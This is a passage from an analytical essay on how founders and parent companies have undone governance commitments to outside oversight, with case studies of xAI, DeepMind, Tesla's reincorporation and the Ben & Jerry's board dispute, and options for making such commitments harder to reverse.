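Court review also takes time. Lin ruled within four weeks of Hegseth's announcement, which is fast for a court. A company may win back a customer it lost in that time, but if the government had suspended Amodei for those four weeks, an interim chief executive could have accepted its terms and handed over the models. An AI removal law should allow immediate suspension only with a judge's prior approval, and should bar the government from negotiating its own contracts with the company during the suspension.

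## How companies have undone commitments to oversight

A founder can often escape an overseer without breaking any rule, because the people who run a company can change its rules first. The table lists six ways to do this, with a lock that would block each one and whose consent each requires at a Delaware company with no special protection in its charter.

| Route | Whose consent it takes | Lock |
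|---|---|---|
| Amend the charter | The board and a majority of all votes | A class vote held by the overseer |
| Move to another state | The board and a majority of all votes | The overseer's consent to any move |
| Merge into another company | Both boards and usually a majority of all votes at the company that disappears | A class vote worded to cover mergers |
| Issue new votes | The board alone, if the charter already authorises the shares | The overseer's consent to new voting shares |
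| Replace the overseers | Whoever appoints them or sets the rules on who may serve | Eligibility rules that only the overseers can change |
| Withhold information | Nobody | A right to documents and to private talks with staff |

Shareholders with a class vote on charter amendments may not get a vote on a merger that has the same effect. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court denied preferred shareholders a class vote on a merger that replaced their shares, because their charter clause covered only amendments. In 1998, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a class vote on a merger to Avatex Corporation's preferred shareholders, whose similar clause included the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The terms of the US Steel golden share include nearly the same phrase.

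If an overseer's power depends on holding a percentage of the votes, a company can weaken that power by issuing new voting shares to others. MPower, the student lender in the *Drakes Landing* case, let two lenders take up to 85% of its shares without a shareholder vote. A separate agreement let the lenders appoint most of the board and veto many decisions, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026). In return, they lent MPower roughly $28 million. This would be harder for a listed company, since stock exchanges generally require a shareholder vote before a company issues a very large number of shares at a discount.

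### xAI drops its public benefit status

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report on the results, as The Decoder explained.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024 and did not announce it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that the company had never delivered the annual reports. The change appeared in records at the office of Nevada's secretary of state, where anyone could have found it, but almost nobody looked. A year later, Tech Brew's *What OpenAI’s profit pivot might mean for its future* (2025) still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation alongside Anthropic. Musk's own lawyer, Marc Toberoff, described it that way the same month,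 in the lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. A campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, eventually found the filings, and CNBC reported them in August 2025.

Dropping its benefit corporation status did not make Musk any harder to remove from xAI, but it ended the company's yearly assessment and its directors' duty to consider the public. xAI announced $6 billion of new funding the same month, so its investors evidently did not mind the change, and some may have preferred it.

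Two mergers followed. xAI combined with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Musk controlled both sides of each deal. xAI is now part of a Texas company whose charter protects his jobs. An independent holder of a class vote on amendments and mergers could have stopped all three steps, but xAI had given no one such a vote.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

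DeepMind's founders wanted outside oversight but could not get their owner to agree to it. Before Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, the founders negotiated a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* revealed the contract in 2019, according to a summary by 9to5Google. It was meant to stop Google from taking sole control of DeepMind's most important technology by giving an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence the laboratory built. Google never disclosed who sat on that board.

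DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. One of their proposals resembled a nonprofit, because they thought such powerful technology "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had invested in DeepMind, which lost £477 million in 2019 alone. In late April 2021, DeepMind's leaders told staff that the talks were over, according to techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. A review council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. DeepMind said publicly that it had explored various structures and still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

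Google had never agreed to the new structure, so it did not clearly break a promise by ending the talks. Nobody outside the two companies can say whether it kept to the 2014 agreement, because the text is secret. The founders' mistake was to wait until after the sale to make the larger request. By then they could no longer refuse to sell, they depended on Google for money and computing power, and they had little to offer in return.

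DeepMind has since become less independent. Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet merged it with the Google Brain team in 2023 and began to count its costs as corporate costs instead of listing it among the experimental "Other Bets". In February 2025, Google dropped its public 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the American military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Google to reconsider.

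When Hassabis became chairman in August 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not appoint a new chief executive for DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs it as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Three engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence in interviews for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google disputes that power is moving to California and says DeepMind keeps separate leadership and research autonomy. The engineers spoke anonymously during a bad year for the laboratory, but the new reporting line is documented.

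A subsidiary's leader can sincerely want outside oversight and still be unable to provide it, because the parent company holds all the votes. To be binding, the commitment to oversight had to be in the sale contract, with an outside party entitled to enforce it.

### Tesla leaves Delaware

Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued over Musk's 2018 pay plan, worth about $56 billion. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the plan. She found that Musk had controlled the negotiations, that several directors were too close to him, and that Tesla had misinformed the shareholders who approved the plan.

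Musk called for Tesla to move its incorporation to Texas within days of a Delaware court striking down his pay plan. Tesla's board put the move to a shareholder vote, and in June 2024 shareholders approved it and voted for the pay plan a second time. Until 2022, Delaware required every shareholder's consent for a direct conversion of this kind, but it had since lowered the requirement to a majority of all outstanding voting shares.

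The Delaware case continued after the move. In December 2024 McCormick ruled that the second vote could not restore the plan, and she awarded Tornetta's lawyers $345 million. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan on 19 December 2025. It held that cancelling the plan was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work, but it did not decide whether the plan had been unfair. The court awarded Tornetta $1 in damages and greatly reduced his lawyers' fees. The restored options could raise Musk's stake to about 18%, closer to the 25% he said he wanted.

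Texas changed its company law in May 2025, eleven months after Tesla's shareholders had agreed to move there. Three of the changes affect shareholders who want to sue:

- A listed company may require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they sue on its behalf. Tesla's board adopted the 3% rule almost at once, without a shareholder vote. Tornetta would now need about 97 million shares, worth roughly $30 billion at the time, or allies who own them.
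- A company's directors get a stronger presumption that they acted properly. A shareholder must overcome it and also show something like fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of the law.
- Companies can usually keep emails and text messages out of the records that shareholders may inspect.

The 3% rule does not cover shareholders who sue over their own rights, such as the right to vote. These changes also do not stop Tesla's directors from dismissing Musk, but outsiders now have much less chance of proving that the directors are too close to him to do so.

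Tesla's defenders can fairly say that its shareholders approved the pay twice and the move to Texas once, and that a holder of nine shares nearly overturned their decision on the pay. Such suits can also enrich lawyers more than shareholders. However, the shareholders voted on Texas law as it stood in June 2024, and a legislature can change the law at any time. An overseer's veto over reincorporation would at least let someone other than the founder judge that risk.

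Delaware's courts will rarely block a company from reincorporating in another state. In *Maffei v. Palkon*, described by Morris James (2026), minority shareholders challenged plans to move TripAdvisor and its parent to Nevada. They argued that Gregory Maffei, who controlled both companies, and the directors would gain because Nevada law made them harder to sue. A lower court let the case proceed under its strictest standard. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in February 2025 because nobody had brought or threatened a particular claim that the move would defeat. A founder who expects such a claim therefore does best to move the company before anyone threatens one.

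### Ben & Jerry's and the board that was supposed to last forever

When Unilever bought the Vermont ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for the brand's social mission. The independent directors would choose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked for it in writing. Unilever appointed the chief executive but had to consult the board in good faith. Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's lawyer at the time, said that permanence set the deal apart, because "it isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

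The arrangement worked tolerably well for two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then sold the Israeli rights to the brand without the board's consent. The directors sued, and the two sides settled in December 2022. The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza. They later expanded the complaint to cover newer events, including a post that Unilever blocked in January 2025 because it mentioned Donald Trump.

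The directors give their account in *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief they filed jointly with the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. They allege that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice-cream business, told the brand's chief executive, Dave Stever, to fix his board: "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Another executive allegedly advised Stever to "limit the board access to management to show you are controlling them". In March 2025 Unilever gave the directors four days to respond to its plan to replace Stever. Unilever denies censoring the brand and says that Stever resigned voluntarily.

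Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive. According to the brief, Magnum had told investors that Ben & Jerry's governance "will not change as a result of the Demerger". Within ten days it adopted new bylaws that limited directors to nine years of service, including years already served. The limit disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2008. Other directors would have to sign a new code of conduct, which they said would give Magnum control over their personal phones. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight board members had gone by late January, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever.

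The directors argue that disqualifying someone amounts to removing them. According to their brief, Magnum replies that it amended the bylaws lawfully and that the directors gave up their right to object when they accepted earlier changes in 2022. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that the defendants also argued that the parent keeps ultimate authority and that the social mission must stay nonpartisan.

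On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. The merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Castel acknowledged that this limit was "in tension with" the authority the agreement gave them (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). He allowed the directors to challenge the new eligibility rules and to pursue missed payments in their own right.

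Five days later, the company named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the brand's charitable foundation. Ben Cohen, one of the founders, said Magnum had added the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A company spokeswoman said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The case and a separate defamation suit by Mittal are ongoing.

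Castel has not decided whether the term limit was lawful, so the directors may still win. But they lost their seats in December, and their successors have already taken over. The agreement needed two more clauses, one giving the independent directors a veto over new eligibility rules and another letting them sue in the company's name at its expense.

The same gap could matter at Anthropic. Delaware lets a company's bylaws set qualifications for directors, so the founders' 50.1% might be enough to adopt a term limit for the directors the trust elects, unless the charter forbids it. A court would probably not let such a bylaw remove directors mid-term, since *Kurtz v. Holbrook* rejected a similar attempt to remove directors by shrinking the board. But the bylaw could still restrict whom the trust elects next.

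### How the four reversals compare

| | What was written down | Who could enforce it | When outsiders learned | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Public benefit status | Shareholders, at most | About 15 months afterwards | None visible |
| DeepMind | A secret review agreement, but no deal on independence | Presumably only those who signed | Five years after the signing; within weeks of the talks ending | Little at the time |
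| Tesla | No promise of its own; Delaware law protected shareholders | Any shareholder, through the courts | Before the vote | Legal fees and bad publicity |
| Ben & Jerry's | A detailed merger agreement | The independent directors, but only on some points | Within weeks | Two years of litigation and a co-founder's resignation |

Outsiders learned early about the changes at Tesla and Ben & Jerry's because shareholders or independent directors had a formal role. Tesla needed its shareholders' votes, and Ben & Jerry's independent directors had already gone to court. At xAI, nobody outside Musk's circle had to agree, so outsiders found out only because a campaign group read state records.

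Detailed drafting made the reversal at Ben & Jerry's slow and expensive, but it did not protect the board. According to the directors, the 2022 settlement alone committed Unilever to about $25 million in charitable and human-rights payments. Such sums are small for a company of Unilever's size and would be trivial for an AI company worth a trillion dollars. Jerry Greenfield, the other founder, also resigned in protest in September 2025 after 47 years.

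These four cases cannot show how often companies break such commitments, because commitments that hold attract less attention and some reversals never become public. OpenAI abandoned its 2024 plan, and its commitment partly held because two attorneys general had the power to object.

### The case for commitments that can be revised

Magnum's strongest argument is about Mittal's conduct. In counterclaims filed on 4 September 2026, it accuses her of abusive and discriminatory behaviour, of appointing friends to the board, and of channelling about $350,000 from the brand's foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers call the accusations a campaign to intimidate her for defending Palestinian rights, and say that Unilever itself once denounced them as slander (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). The directors say in their brief that an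 audit of the foundation found no wrongdoing, but also that Unilever never gave them the audit report.

No court has ruled on these accusations. Under the merger agreement, only a majority of the independent directors could ask for Mittal's removal, and if she had filled the board with friends, they would presumably refuse. A permanent board that chooses its own members can protect a mission for decades, but it can also keep a bad chair in place that long. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors also choose their successors, so the same problem could arise there.

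The objection is weaker when others can revise the commitment but the founder cannot do so alone. A court could have the power to remove an overseer for proven misconduct, much as the Danish authority can at foundations. Magnum could then have presented its evidence against Mittal without changing the rules for everyone else. Companies also have at least three intermediate options for changing the rules themselves.

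A company could agree that any change weakening its overseers takes effect only after six months, and that the overseers keep all their powers until then. The delay has to be longer than a dismissal takes. The 21 days of notice that OpenAI gives California would be enough time to go to court, but the WilmerHale inquiry into Altman's dismissal took about three months. Changes that strengthen oversight could take effect immediately. The drawback is that a company with a bad rule would have to keep it for six months, which is a long time in AI.

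The charter could let amendments take effect only after the company publishes them. Meeting this requirement would take almost no effort, and it would have made xAI's 2024 change public. It helps only if someone who reads the notice has the power to object.

A change could require consent from three parties, such as the trustees, the outside shareholders voting without the founders, and a public authority. Suppose they decide independently, and each would approve a good change 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time.

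| Consent needed | Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One named party | 80% | 30% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 22% |
| All three | 51% | 3% |

Requiring approval from two of the three overseers blocks more bad changes and allows more good ones than relying on a single overseer. Requiring approval from all three blocks nearly every bad change but also about half of the good ones. Critics of permanent commitments fear this kind of lock-in. A founder who thinks a mistaken loosening of oversight would be catastrophic might still require all three.

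The figures depend on the parties being independent. If the same people sit on two of the bodies, as nine directors do at OpenAI, the two will nearly always agree, and together they can approve a change without the third. Outside shareholders are independent of the founders, but they may all favour a change that makes the company more profitable and less safe. A public authority has no shares to protect, though it may want the company's technology for itself. But the parties' interests differ, so a founder would have to persuade two of them with different arguments, in public, while the old overseers could still dismiss him.
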